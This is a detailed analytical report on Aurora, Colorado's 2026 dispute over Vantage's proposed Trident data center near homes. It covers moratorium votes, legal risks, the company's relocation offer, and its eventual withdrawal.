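Later decisions left this approach in place but helped developers in other ways. Since *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), a property owner has been able to take a takings claim straight to federal court without first suing in state court. In 2016 the Colorado Supreme Court struck down Fort Collins's five-year moratorium on fracking because it conflicted with the state's oil and gas law. Colorado has no comparable system of state permits for data centers, so that ruling is more relevant to how long a moratorium can last than to whether a city can impose one on data centers.

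Coffman said in October that the city should enact an "indefinite moratorium". That would have been legally riskier than the ten months the council chose. Without an end date and a list of work to finish, a pause can look less like planning and more like a ban that skipped the usual process for changing the zoning.

Developers have challenged data center moratoriums elsewhere. Hill County, Texas, repealed one in June 2026 after a federal lawsuit and adopted a new approval process, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). The firm thought the repeal supported the suit's claim that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects. After *Droste*, that argument would be much weaker in Colorado. Vorys lists other possible grounds for a challenge, including that a local government singled out data centers without adequate legal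 reasons or skipped required notices, hearings or findings. Aurora could avoid the procedural mistakes by taking its time, but that would also let more applications in.

### "Regardless of the litigation risk"

On October 5, a week after the angry council meeting, Coffman came out in favor of stopping Trident "regardless of the litigation risk that the city may face". *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project* (Harford, 2026) described the move as a response to the public backlash. The city did face a risk of litigation, and the size of that risk depended on how it tried to stop the project.

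The safest way to stop Trident was to find that the site plan broke an existing rule. For example, if Vantage's drawings showed equipment that would exceed the noise limits, the planning director could have rejected the plan or required changes, and a court would probably have upheld the decision. The city needed evidence of a violation, and residents had seen little information about Trident's equipment.

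The council could also have waited for the director's decision and called it up for review. But people who decide a particular application are supposed to judge it with an open mind, and Vantage could have argued that Mayor Coffman's statement showed he had made up his mind before seeing the evidence. Coffman might have had to stay out of the vote.

The city's most direct option was to apply a moratorium or a new setback to Trident while its application was pending, but it needed the health and safety exception to do so. Its best argument would have been that Trident could put many diesel generators and a constant hum next to homes, and that an approval might restrict what the city could do for years. If the city waited for proof of harm, the law might no longer allow it to act. The city could also have argued that Vantage had no vested right and that *Droste* supports a pause while officials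 write better rules.

Vantage had good answers. Its buildings were not due until 2028, so it was hard to see what needed immediate protection in October 2026. Aurora already had nine data centers and had not declared any of them an emergency. In August, the council had chosen to leave pending projects alone. A judge would have wanted to know what the city had learned about health and safety since then, apart from how many people opposed Trident. If the zoning allowed data centers by right, Vantage could also say it had relied on that zoning when it chose the land.

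Vantage probably had the better argument about which rules applied, but Aurora did not necessarily face a very large bill. The vested rights law compensates developers for spending after an approval, which Trident did not have. A claim that the city had taken Vantage's property would also have been hard to win, since a ban on data centers would have left the company free to sell the land or seek approval for another use. Aurora's most likely loss was a court order to finish reviewing the site plan under the old rules, plus its own lawyers' fees and perhaps some of Vantage's. A mayor under pressure from angry homeowners might have accepted that risk.

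Vantage also had reasons to avoid a lawsuit. A case could easily have taken a year or more, and winning would only have sent the application back to the planning director, still unapproved and with the neighbors still angry. Both sides therefore had something to gain from a deal, which helps explain the offer Vantage made later in October.

If Trident needed conditional use approval, the commission could have refused the project after a hearing under the existing code, without a moratorium or an emergency. The city would still have had to base its refusal on the code's criteria and on evidence about this site.

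Aurora's city attorney, Pete Schulte, seems to have made no public statement about any of this. The mayor and council chose him in September 2024, when Coffman said Schulte had helped the city through "some of its toughest legal challenges", according to the City of Aurora's *City Council Selects Pete Schulte as City Attorney* (2024). City attorneys usually give such advice in private, because a published memo on the weaknesses in the city's case would help the other side. Coffman's mention of litigation risk suggests that someone had raised the subject, but it doesn't show how serious that person thought the risk was.

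## The first attempts at a moratorium, August to mid-October 2026

Mayor Coffman cast the vote that defeated a pause on new data centers two months before he called for stopping Trident whatever the litigation risk. The pause was Amy Wiles's idea. She had organized the June town hall after getting many emails calling for a moratorium, according to KOAA's *Aurora residents to weigh in on future data center development*. At the time, she wanted to hear from residents and experts before proposing any restrictions.

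### The votes on August 10

By August 10 the council had two competing resolutions to consider. Wiles proposed pausing new applications and ordering stricter rules, which would limit where developers could put data centers and require setbacks, buffers, and special or conditional use permits. Curtis Gardner proposed ordering new standards but letting applications continue. Denver7 reported that members argued for two hours.

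Wiles's resolution failed 6 to 5. Sentinel Colorado reported that Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Gardner, Stephanie Hancock and Angela Lawson opposed it, and that Coffman broke the tie. The five supporters must therefore have been Wiles, Alison Coombs, Gianina Horton, Alli Jackson and Ruben Medina. Gardner's resolution passed 7 to 4, with Coombs, Jackson, Medina and Wiles against. Horton was apparently the only member who supported both.

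The August resolution called for a ban on evaporative cooling and for setbacks and landscape buffers around data centers in certain areas, such as mixed-use developments. It also gave Batchelor, the city manager, 35 days to recommend changes, which could go beyond those two rules. The zoning code did not change that night, because the council still had to draft the rules and vote on them.

The cooling ban would have changed little, since Aurora's water standards already ruled out new evaporative systems. The utility drew up those standards in 2023 and the city put them into code in 2025, according to Cole in *As Drought Deepens, Colorado Still Has No Rules For Data Center Water Use*. The standards cover how much water a project would use and how much would evaporate instead of returning to the system. For people living near a proposed data center, the setbacks and buffers were the more important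 part of Gardner's resolution.

The resolution exempted projects already in the development process. It is unclear when Vantage filed its site plan. If it filed before August 10, the exemption probably covered Trident, and Wiles's pause, which applied to new applications, might not have stopped the project either. If Vantage filed later, the pause could have kept Trident out of the review process, and Coffman's vote made a large difference to the neighborhoods around Windler.

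### Was the pause indefinite or six months long?

News reports differ on what Wiles proposed. Sentinel Colorado described an indefinite pause, but Denver7 and The Center Square described a six-month moratorium while the city adopted development standards.

The reports most likely differ because there were two proposals. Sentinel Colorado reported that a separate plan for a six-month moratorium came off the agenda at the start of the meeting. The other two outlets probably mistook its length for that of the resolution that went to a vote. Some residents at the meeting may have confused the two as well, because they thanked the council for considering a six-month moratorium.

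So the council most likely voted on a pause with no fixed end date. Wiles said she wanted to give the city time to write rules, and a pause that lasts until the rules are ready is indefinite even if everyone expects it to take a few months. The lack of an end date therefore doesn't mean she wanted a permanent ban.

### The case for a pause and the case against

Wiles told The Center Square that a moratorium would give the city time to research best practices and listen to residents before it wrote regulations. She wanted larger setbacks from neighborhoods and public reporting of energy and water use. She also supported a cost-benefit analysis comparing what a data center would bring in with the water, energy and infrastructure it would need. She said nobody had to build next to neighborhoods because plenty of industrial and warehouse land was available.

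Her side had a recent example in Denver of what can happen when rules come late. In May, residents of Elyria-Swansea and neighboring Globeville spent more than two hours telling the Denver City Council about the CoreSite data center being built near their homes. Several council members said they regretted allowing it. The council president, Amanda Sandoval, apologized and called it "a misstep", Denver7 reported. By then the building was a few months from completion, and Denver's new moratorium did not apply to it.

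Some Aurora council members who opposed a pause said data centers contributed significantly to city revenue and that they didn't want to drive business away. Batchelor said the industry had generated more than $24 million, though Sentinel Colorado did not say over how many years. Sentinel Colorado had earlier reported that the QTS campus alone had paid $4.55 million in property taxes, which also support public schools.

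A pause on new applications would not have affected revenue from data centers that were already open. It would have delayed revenue from future ones, and the city would have lost that money only if developers went elsewhere. The industry says they would. *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development* (Wilson, 2026) quotes Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, as saying that moratoriums signal that a place is "closed for business". Diorio has an obvious interest in saying so, but a developer with a customer waiting may well choose a city that is accepting applications. Pauses in neighboring places, however, reduced the competition for projects and made a rush of applications to Aurora more likely.

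Gardner said the standards would provide "appropriate safeguards" for residents and businesses. Some residents also preferred a middle course, including Makenna Green, who favored "educated building" over rushing. She told Denver7 that cities learn more as companies build data centers.

Mayor Coffman gave a narrower reason, saying the decision came down to the 30-day timeline in Gardner's resolution, apparently meaning the 35 days. The argument was sensible if the city could keep to the schedule. Developers need time to prepare a site plan, so few new projects could qualify under the old rules if the new ones were only weeks away, but more could if the new rules were delayed.

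One resident, Arvin Martinez, brought up electricity bills that night. Neither resolution could do much about them, because the city has no authority over Xcel's rates.

### What happened to the 35 days

The 35 days ended on September 14, but the council had already discussed city staff's proposals at a study session on August 24. According to Govly's short meeting summary, *Study Session of the Aurora City Council, August 24, 2026* (2026), members went over zoning, buffer zones, noise and screening, took no final votes, and asked staff for revised proposals, including smaller buffer zones. The summary is too brief to show who wanted smaller buffers or how much smaller. If it is accurate, the council was considering less separation from homes five weeks before Trident's neighbors came to protest.

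Members also disagreed about whether large data centers should face different standards from small ones. "I fail to see why we wouldn't want different standards," Coffman told them, according to Denver7. The mayor's view is reasonable, since a company's server room and a campus like Trident affect their neighbors very differently. Horton wanted the city to study noise more closely, even if that was costly. The council planned to vote on the evaporative cooling ban at its next meeting, but Batchelor expected a final vote on the full set of rules in late September or early October.

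Batchelor may well have met the deadline, because it was for recommendations and the council had draft rules to discuss after two weeks. The council took longer. Harford reported that on October 22 Coffman was still calling for the city to adopt "the necessary regulations" without delay. Calls for new rules continued in early November, according to *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs* (Harford, 2026). Coffman had rejected a pause because of the quick timetable, but by mid-October the city still didn't have the full set of rules or a pause.

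Wiles had doubted the process from the start, telling The Center Square in August that, given how the majority was voting, the result would "favor large business over community concerns."

### How other Colorado governments paused

Aurora's schedule looks very short compared with those of other Colorado governments. Denver's council voted unanimously in May for a one-year moratorium. It runs until May 21, 2027, while a working group of utilities, unions, industry, advocacy groups and residents prepares recommendations, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom*. Larimer County, north of Denver, stopped accepting and processing applications in January 2026. Two weeks later it extended the pause to August, according to Larimer County's *Data Center Regulations*, and has since extended it again. Boulder County moved faster, beginning a six-month pause in June and adopting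 its rules on November 10, according to Boulder County's *DC-26-0003*.

| Place | Length of pause | Terms and results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | One year, to May 21, 2027 | Exempts the CoreSite building under construction but stops later phases | Denver7; Axios |
| Jefferson County | Extended in May 2026 to March 2027 | County zoning has no clear definition of a data center | Wilson |
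| Larimer County | January 2026 to February 2027, after two extensions | Stops both accepting and processing applications in unincorporated areas | Larimer County; Wilson |
| Boulder County | Six months from June 2026 | New code prohibits data centers with more than 50 kilowatts of computing load | Boulder County; Wilson |
| Broomfield | 18 months from July 2026 | Applies to data centers using 10 megawatts or more | Wilson |
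| Woodland Park | 18 months | A council member wanted to avoid restricting ordinary server rooms | Wilson |
| Monument | Six months | Enacted in a conservative county | Wilson |
| Lochbuie | Five years | Longest in the state as of August 2026 | Wilson |

An indefinite moratorium in Aurora would have been unusual in Colorado and harder to defend in court. All of these pauses have an end date, even Lochbuie's, but Jefferson and Larimer counties both extended theirs, so a pause announced as six months could last longer.

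The pauses also differ in what they stop. Broomfield's 10-megawatt threshold exempts small server rooms but would almost certainly have covered a campus of Trident's size. In Denver, CoreSite's building could go ahead because construction was far along and the developer already had its approvals. Vantage's project at Windler met neither condition. Larimer County's wording is the closest to what Trident's opponents needed, because a stop on processing can freeze applications already filed. In Aurora, a pause like that could still have conflicted with the state law protecting pending applications.

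Boulder County's experience shows that a county can write rules on time during a pause, but its rules come close to a ban. A 100-megawatt data center would be 2,000 times the county's limit. Aurora's council wanted standards that would let large data centers operate near a growing city without making their neighbors miserable, and those are harder to write than a near-ban.

Still, a government can sometimes change its rules without a moratorium. Weld County updated its zoning code in April to allow data centers under 50 megawatts in industrial areas. In June, Longmont capped data centers' energy use at 5% of the region's grid, or 100 megawatts. Wilson mentions no moratorium in either place. Gardner's approach could have worked if the council had settled on a few clear limits in August and adopted them quickly.

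### Coffman changes sides

Trident's neighbors confronted the council on September 28, and a week later Harford reported that Mayor Coffman wanted to halt the project. By October 15 Coffman also wanted a broader pause, and he called a special meeting to reconsider a moratorium, according to Harford (2026) in *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium*. Harford again credited Wiles with proposing a pause on development so that the city could write new policies, an idea that Coffman's vote had defeated in August.

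The public backlash was one likely reason for the change. Coffman also had a substantive reason to reconsider, because the fast timetable that had justified the August vote had not produced a full set of rules. His public statements about the change don't show which reason mattered more, but the rules were already late in September, and he came out against Trident only after the crowd did.

By October 19, Mayor Coffman had canceled the special meeting for lack of votes (Harford, 2026, *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes*). He said that without the missing votes, "the passage of an indefinite data center moratorium is unlikely."

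It is not clear whose votes Coffman meant or why those members withheld them. The shortage is surprising because five members had supported Wiles's pause in August, and Coffman's vote would have made six out of eleven. If all five still supported it and could attend, they and Coffman would have had the simple majority needed. If one of them was absent or had changed position, and the August opponents all voted no again, the best possible result was a 5–5 tie, and a tied motion normally fails.

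Another possible explanation is that Coffman needed the votes of one or two of the August opponents, because cities often require more than a simple majority for an emergency measure that takes effect immediately. Some members may also have objected to the word "indefinite" and been willing to vote for a pause with an end date. A scheduling conflict alone is a less likely explanation, because the council rejected a moratorium on October 26, a week after the cancellation.

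## Vantage's relocation offer and the mayor's refusal

Vantage's relocation offer became public on October 22, three days after Mayor Coffman canceled the special meeting for lack of votes. Harford reported that the company wanted Aurora to hold off on both a moratorium and new data center rules for 90 days while it looked for another site. A pause starting that day would have ended on January 20, 2027.

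### What Vantage offered

Vantage asked the city council to adopt no moratorium and no new standards for a fixed number of days, a commitment anyone could check. The company's own commitment was much looser. It said it would look for land farther from homes, but it expressed at most an intention to move there, so it could reject every site it found without breaking its word.

The offer's value to the neighbors depended on terms that remain unclear. These include whether Vantage would suspend its application at Windler during the search, whether it would withdraw the application once it found a site, and what would happen if it had found none after 90 days.

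The suspension matters most because Aurora's planning director can approve a site plan without a public hearing. If the city had kept reviewing Trident during the pause, Vantage could have won approval while the council was holding off on new rules, and finished the 90 days in a stronger position than it started. A written promise to suspend the application would have prevented this, and a company that really meant to leave would have lost little by making it.

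It is unclear who signed the offer and whether it went to the mayor, the council or city staff. Coffman could not have granted the pause alone, since the council votes on moratoriums and zoning rules.

Ninety days is a short time to find a site for a data center. Vantage would have needed a large piece of land with suitable zoning, a willing seller and a realistic prospect of perhaps hundreds of megawatts from Xcel. It would also have needed to file a new site plan within the 90 days to be safe from a moratorium adopted on day 91. Vantage builds much the same building everywhere, which would have saved time on the drawings, but it would still have had to plan roads, drainage and power lines for the new site. Unless the company already had some sites in mind, it was likely to ask for more time in January.

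Vantage already held 35 acres about half a mile from the first Trident building, but that land was not an obvious solution because it is a third the size of the Trident lot and in the same part of the city.

### Why ask for a pause on the standards too?

Vantage had a clear reason to oppose a moratorium, because it could not move within Aurora if the city stopped accepting applications. Its request to delay the standards is harder to explain.

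In mid-September the council banned evaporative cooling at future data centers but remained divided over how far they should be from homes, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026). This setback was therefore the most important rule still undecided when Vantage later asked for its pause, and it should not have bothered a company looking for land far from homes very much.

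The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026) describes the version of the proposal before the council in early December. That version would bar data centers within 750 feet of residentially zoned land and make them a conditional use from there out to half a mile. Neither restriction would apply beyond half a mile.

The effect at Windler would have been very different. If the 108-acre lot is roughly square, about 2,170 feet on a side, and a residential zone starts at one edge, the 750-foot ban would cover about a third of the lot and leave room for two buildings. But the whole lot would be within half a mile of the residential zone, so Trident would need a hearing and the planning commission's approval wherever Vantage put the buildings.

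So delaying the setback would have helped Vantage most if its new site was also fairly close to houses, or if it wanted to protect its existing application. State law probably protected that application anyway.

Vantage may have had more innocent reasons for this half of the request. The December distances came after the offer, and in October Vantage could not know whether the council would settle on 750 feet or 3,000. A developer about to spend millions on land wants to know which rules will apply. New noise limits could also affect a campus miles from the nearest house. Still, the city could have asked Vantage to drop this half of the request, and would have learned from the answer how far from homes the company was prepared to move.

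### Coffman's refusal

Mayor Coffman rejected both parts of the offer. He told residents and the company that he would not support delaying an indefinite moratorium or regulations to prevent another case like Trident, Harford reported.

That reason applies more to future projects than to Trident. Rules for future data centers would not have moved Trident, because its application was already on file. Coffman's separate plan for Trident was to halt it and accept the risk of a lawsuit. If he believed the city could simply stop the project, he had no reason to give Vantage anything for leaving. But the city might well have lost in court, and Coffman was turning down a possible settlement.

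The mayor refused to delay the moratorium even though he did not have the votes to pass it, and Vantage could see that too. It may have made the offer anyway because it expected angry residents to change some council members' minds, or because it wanted to give the reluctant members a respectable reason to keep waiting.

The offer was awkward for Curtis Gardner because accepting it would have prevented the moratorium but delayed the new standards, which were the point of Gardner's August resolution. It is unclear how Gardner or the other council members answered Vantage. The residents who came to the council four days later still wanted a moratorium, so the possible move had evidently not persuaded them to wait.

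### How a moratorium could keep Trident at Windler

A moratorium usually applies to new applications. If Aurora had adopted one of that kind in October, Vantage could not have applied to build on a better site in the city, but its Windler application would have kept whatever protection state law gave it. The company's only remaining option in Aurora would have been the Windler site, next to the homes.

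This could affect Vantage's choice, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the finished campus would be worth $100 million to the company at any site, and Trident has a 50% chance of surviving the city's review and any lawsuits. Staying at Windler is then worth $50 million on average. A quieter site in Aurora has a 90% chance but costs $20 million more in land, redesign and delay, so moving there is worth $70 million. A site outside the city also has a 90% chance but costs $45 million more, so it is worth $45 million.

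Moving within Aurora is worth $70 million to Vantage, staying and fighting at Windler is worth $50 million, and leaving the city is worth $45 million. With no moratorium, Vantage moves within Aurora. A moratorium on new applications removes that option, so the company stays and fights at Windler, which leaves the neighbors worse off than if the council had done nothing.

If the campaign against Trident lowers its chance of survival from 50% to 40%, staying is worth only $40 million, and Vantage leaves the city. Refusing the offer could therefore work, but only if the city and the residents damaged Trident's prospects at Windler more than the moratorium damaged the alternatives. Coffman's threat to stop the project whatever the legal risk may have damaged those prospects even if the city's legal case was poor, because a lawsuit would have taken time that Vantage could have spent building somewhere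 else.

### What each side stood to gain or lose

If the city had granted the pause and Vantage had found a suitable site in Aurora, the people around Windler would have gained the most, because they would have been rid of the campus without waiting for a court ruling. Vantage would have had to pay for new land and redraw its plans, but it would have kept its place in the Denver market and avoided a fight with homeowners. The city would have avoided a lawsuit and kept the tax revenue.

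It would also have had to judge the relocated campus under the old rules, which offered limited protection from noise, so anyone living near the new site would have had good reason to object.

The risk of the pause was that other developers could use it too. With a publicly announced end date, every company with a nearly finished site plan would have known exactly when to file. The Denver Focal reported that a 385,000-square-foot Microsoft data center entered the city's review process hours before the council voted on a moratorium in November. That project is about 45% of Trident's size. Site plans take months to prepare, so a 90-day pause would probably have brought in only a few such applications, but the city could still have moved one campus away from homes and admitted another near them.

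A pause followed by a failed search would have been the worst result for the city. In late January it would still have had to deal with Trident, plus any applications that other developers had filed in the meantime, without any new rules. The neighbors would have lost three months and perhaps some momentum, since it is hard to fill a council chamber again after telling people that the problem may solve itself. Vantage would have lost little more than the money it spent on the search, while the city would have accepted the delay before knowing whether the search would succeed.

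If the city had refused the pause and Vantage had still found a site in Aurora, the company would have had to wait for any moratorium in force to end. It would probably have kept the Windler application active as a fallback, leaving the neighbors under threat for months. Vantage could not have relied on the moratorium's announced end date, since Larimer County had already extended its own moratorium twice.

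If the site was outside the city, the move would have given the neighbors as complete a win as a pause, and Aurora would have lost the revenue. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute, a research group, says developers sometimes respond to local opposition by moving to nearby places with weaker protections. It cites a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. The institute has an interest in stressing such cases because they support its argument for a federal moratorium, but the developers' incentive to move is clear enough.

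Vantage would not have had to go nearly that far, because Adams and Arapahoe counties had no moratorium as of June. A campus on unincorporated land a few miles away could still have drawn its power from Xcel, so moving it there would not have helped residents worried about their electricity bills.

In the remaining case, with no pause and no other site, the dispute would have gone back to Windler, with Vantage pressing for a decision under the old rules and the city looking for grounds to refuse. That would have been bad for everyone, and a court might have ordered the city to finish its review. But if the council had used the time to adopt a moratorium or a setback, Aurora would at least have protected other neighborhoods from the next project. For the city and the neighbors, this would still have been better than granting a pause and getting nothing in return.

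The pause would therefore have made a difference only if Aurora had a good site, Vantage could file for it within 90 days, and a moratorium would otherwise have passed in time to block it. Vantage could look for land without the city's agreement, and a moratorium in Aurora would not have stopped it from building elsewhere.

### Other answers the city could have given

Coffman's refusal was reasonable because the offer contained so few firm promises. But the city had options other than accepting the offer as it stood or rejecting it.

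The council could have passed a moratorium with an exception that let Trident relocate. It would have stopped all new applications except from a developer that withdrew a pending application for a site near homes and filed for a similar or smaller project at least half a mile from any residential zone. A relocation rule for Trident did go to the council in November, alongside another proposed moratorium, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026).

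Other developers could have complained that the city had written a law for one company. The council could have given them a decent answer if it had worded the exception generally, because moving a large campus away from houses is a sensible reason to treat an application differently. People living near the new site might have been harder to satisfy. The exception would have needed to include the new noise and setback rules, or the city would have moved the problem to a place with fewer voters.

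The city could also have demanded a signed agreement under which Vantage withdrew first. That would have been the safest arrangement for the neighbors, but Vantage would have liked it least because it would have given up its protected application before it had another place to build. The company would have been very unlikely to agree without a promise that it could file elsewhere under known rules. The city could not have fully guaranteed this, because a council generally can't sign away its own or a later council's power to pass laws.

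A more realistic agreement would have suspended the Windler application on the day of signing. City staff would have stopped reviewing it, and Vantage would have agreed not to count the delay against the city in court. Vantage would also have given the city a signed withdrawal that took effect when the city accepted a complete application for a new site. The hard part would have been deciding what happened if the search for a new site failed. Letting Vantage restart its old application under the old rules would have gained the neighbors only a delay, while requiring it to withdraw anyway would have put all the risk on the company. The parties might have compromised by letting Vantage return to Windler under the new setback, with a hearing.

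*Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a Michigan bill that would require a related kind of agreement. A data center could not get local approval for its site plan or connect to the grid until its operator signed a binding agreement with the community, covering subjects such as water use, local hiring and who pays for infrastructure. Such a law would give residents something they can enforce, but it addresses the terms for building a data center, not relocating one.

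Aurora would have needed to negotiate in public. WilmerHale also describes a complaint alleging that Chatham County's moratorium came out of "closed-door" discussions among officials. Residents who already suspected developers and officials of betraying them would have been at least as suspicious of a private deal with Vantage.

The simplest answer was probably to adopt the setback at once and keep accepting applications. Vantage could then have moved to any properly zoned site far enough from homes, and no other developer could have used the delay to apply to build right next to a neighborhood. This approach, which didn't require trusting anyone's intentions, was close to what Gardner had proposed in August. The obstacle was the council, which had been unable to agree on a distance in September and was still considering one in December.

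### The October 26 vote

Four days after news of the offer, the council rejected a moratorium while residents called out "shame". Harford reported that neighbors cheered when Gary Zimmerman told the members, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us."

The vote count is unclear. Coffman and the five members who supported a pause in August would have made a majority, so unless the measure needed more than a simple majority, at least one of the five must have been absent, abstained or voted no.

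Although Denver7 described the August pause as an emergency resolution, Coffman's single vote decided it, so a simple majority seems to have been enough for that kind of resolution. The October proposal may have taken a different legal form with a higher threshold.

It is also unclear whether any member gave Vantage's offer as a reason for voting no. The offer isn't needed to explain the result, since Coffman was already short of votes before it became public, and the members who opposed a pause in August had given other reasons. But some of them may have heard from Vantage privately before October 22, and a promise to look elsewhere would have made it easier to vote against a crowd.

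Whether the moratorium would have helped the people who were shouting depends on what it covered. If it covered only new applications, it would have left Trident in the city's review process and prevented Vantage from moving it elsewhere in Aurora. If it also stopped the city from processing applications already on file, it could have halted Trident, and Vantage would probably have sued. Coffman's phrase, a moratorium on "new data centers", could mean either, and residents could reasonably have taken it to cover a campus that nobody had started building.

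The vote gave Vantage much of what it had requested without requiring anything in return. Aurora still had no moratorium and no residential setback. Harford (2026) reported in *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push* that another attempt at a moratorium had failed by November 10. The council did not pass one until November 23, which was 32 days after the offer became public, so Vantage and every other developer got more than a third of the 90-day pause Vantage had requested. The setback was still undecided on December 7, about halfway through the 90 days.

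The city's delay after refusing the offer deserves more criticism than the refusal itself. Turning down a pause makes sense if the city then acts quickly, but Aurora delayed anyway, so it risked new applications without even getting the old one suspended. Most of the responsibility lies with the council majority, since Coffman was trying to pass a moratorium at the time, though he had cast the deciding vote against one in August.

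### Freeman's statement

On November 6, fifteen days after reporting the offer, Harford quoted a statement from Mark Freeman of Vantage: "No decision has been made to relocate the project."

Freeman is Vantage's vice president for global marketing and helps lead communications for the industry's trade group, according to the Data Center Coalition's *Mark Freeman*. A Vantage press release also lists Freeman as a press contact. The statement was therefore the company's official position, but Freeman's job is to speak for Vantage and probably not to choose its sites.

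The statement is consistent with the October offer, because Vantage had offered only to search for another site, not to move. It would have been true whether the company was close to buying land or had stopped looking. Vantage had reasons to be careful in either case. Announcing that it meant to abandon the site would have made it hard to press the city to approve a site plan there, and the owner of any replacement land could have raised the price on learning that Vantage had already decided to leave.

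To people living beside the site, though, the statement must have sounded like a retreat. They had heard in October that Vantage was looking for somewhere else, and now the company was telling them it might stay. The statement also supported Coffman's decision to refuse the pause, because Vantage, two weeks into the period it had requested, was still unwilling to say it would leave. Sentinel Colorado was still quoting Freeman's statement on November 18, less than a week before news broke that Vantage had given up the site.

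## The November moratorium and Vantage's withdrawal

On November 6, Harford reported that Mayor Coffman was again pursuing a moratorium, less than two weeks after the October 26 defeat, while others called for new regulations and a ban on tax breaks for data centers. That attempt also failed, but the council passed a moratorium on November 23. By then Vantage had very probably decided to leave Windler, and a Microsoft data center planned about a mile to the north had just entered the city's review.

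### The ban on tax breaks

The tax-break ban did better than the moratorium at first. Harford reported that the ban had advanced by November 10, which suggests that the council still had to take a final vote. It is unclear whether the ban became law.

A city can attract a data center by refunding some of the sales and use tax that its tenant pays on equipment. (Use tax applies to goods bought elsewhere and brought into the city.) Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tenant installs $1 billion of equipment and replaces it three times over 20 years at the same price. Each percentage point of tax on the $4 billion total would bring the city $40 million, and refunding half would cost it $20 million. No tax break for Trident is known.

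Alison Coombs, who had supported the August pause, saw little need for the ban because the council already votes on each of these incentives. A majority could refuse any tax break without a ban, and a later majority could repeal the ban. It would mainly have discouraged developers from asking. It would also have taken a bargaining tool from the city, since Aurora could otherwise have offered Vantage a refund to help pay for moving the campus away from homes.

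The five members who opposed the August pause may have been behind the ban on tax breaks. Harford's November 6 article lists all five (Andrews, Bergan, Gardner, Hancock and Lawson) among its subjects, along with Coffman. The ban would have let them respond to angry residents without closing the city to new applications. It might have made Trident less profitable, but it would not have moved the buildings or reduced the fan noise.

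### The Trident relocation rule

By November 18, another moratorium was heading for a vote together with a rule on relocating Trident, according to Sentinel Colorado. The pairing makes sense because the rule could have let Vantage move the project from Windler despite the moratorium.

The rule's actual terms are unclear. It would most likely have been an exception letting Vantage apply for a substitute site during the moratorium, but the company would still have needed land where the zoning allowed a data center. The rule might instead have rezoned a particular property, which would have solved that problem but given the new site's neighbors a reason to fight the rezoning.

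The substitute site was probably near Powhaton Road, which Sentinel Colorado listed among the subjects of its article. The road runs north and south, east of E-470, where Aurora still has a lot of open land. But the road is long, so its name alone doesn't show how far the campus would have been from the nearest house.

It is also unclear whether the council adopted the relocation rule. If it did, Vantage may be able to apply for a new site right away. Otherwise, it probably has to wait until October 2027 to file anything new in Aurora. Baxtel had listed 2028 as Trident's planned year, and a replacement that entered review in late 2027 would be very unlikely to open by then. Without the rule, a company with a customer waiting would have good reason to look outside the city.

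### The moratorium of November 23

The council passed the moratorium on a Monday evening, and Harford's report appeared shortly before 7:30. The pause lasts through September 2027, or 311 days if it runs to the end of that month. How each member voted is unclear.

The moratorium evidently exempts at least some applications that were already on file, since Microsoft's was under review when the council voted and the project was still moving forward on December 1. The measure therefore seems narrower than the Denver Focal's description of it as a pause on new data center construction. Taken literally, a pause on construction would stop builders from starting work on projects the city had already approved.

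Trident's site plan had been under review since October at the latest, so the moratorium would probably have exempted it too, unless the council wrote special terms for Trident. The neighborhoods around Windler therefore got relief mainly because Vantage decided to leave.

The moratorium still matters to those neighborhoods. If Vantage formally withdrew its application, anyone who wants to build a data center on the same land must file a new one, which the city will not accept until the moratorium ends. By then, the council should have had time to adopt a minimum distance between data centers and homes.

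A council can generally repeal its own legislation early or extend it with another vote. Extending this moratorium beyond November 23, 2027, would carry some legal risk because it would then last longer than the one year that the US Supreme Court mentioned in the Lake Tahoe case.

In August, Aurora was one of the larger places in the area still taking applications. Its moratorium is now due to outlast those in Denver, Jefferson County and Larimer County, which are scheduled to end between February and May 2027. Unless those governments extend their pauses or adopt strict rules, developers will be able to apply there months before they can in Aurora.

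### When and why Vantage left

Vantage very probably decided before the vote. In Harford's report that evening, Coffman told residents, "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed." Coffman would have had little reason to say this if Trident was still under review.

The Denver Focal's November 29 account supports the same order of events. It says neighbors thought they had won because Vantage had agreed to relocate and the council was "poised" to impose a moratorium.

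The decision must have become public between November 18 and November 24. On the afternoon of November 18, Sentinel Colorado was still quoting the company's statement that it had made no decision to relocate. The Denver Focal reported the withdrawal on November 24, but it was passing on a report by the television station 9News, which may have come out earlier.

News reports describe Vantage's decision differently. The Denver Focal wrote on November 24 that the company had withdrawn its proposal, and five days later that it had agreed to relocate. Harford wrote on December 1 that it had abandoned the site. These accounts could all be true, but their legal consequences differ. A developer that formally withdraws an application gives up whatever protection it had from later rules. One that only announces a move can leave the application on file, and might be able to revive it under the old rules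 if it can't find another site. It is unclear whether Vantage sent the city a formal withdrawal.

Harford attributed the withdrawal to community concerns about the nearby neighborhoods. The Denver Focal instead mentioned pressure over energy use and transparency. Harford's explanation is more convincing because she had covered the dispute for two months and because it fits Vantage's October offer to look for land farther from homes. Energy use is a poor reason to change sites, since the campus would need about as much electricity anywhere else.

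The neighbors' anger made the site more expensive for Vantage by turning the mayor against it and raising the chance of a lawsuit, but anger alone doesn't make a site unusable. In late November, the company also had to consider that the council might soon stop it from applying elsewhere. If the relocation rule would let it apply anyway, leaving Windler would have become much more attractive. The words "agreed to relocate" would fit such a deal between Vantage and the city, though there is no direct evidence of one.

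Vantage could withdraw the project and keep the land. The Denver Focal wrote that it was unclear what the company planned for the site or whether another developer would step in. Baxtel lists Vantage's other 35 acres nearby as secured for future expansion, which could mean that the company bought the land or only has an option to buy it. Withdrawing Trident would not have affected that parcel, but a data center there would need its own application. Vantage may still be looking for a site elsewhere in Aurora, since it reportedly agreed to relocate the project rather than cancel it.

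### Why the council changed its mind

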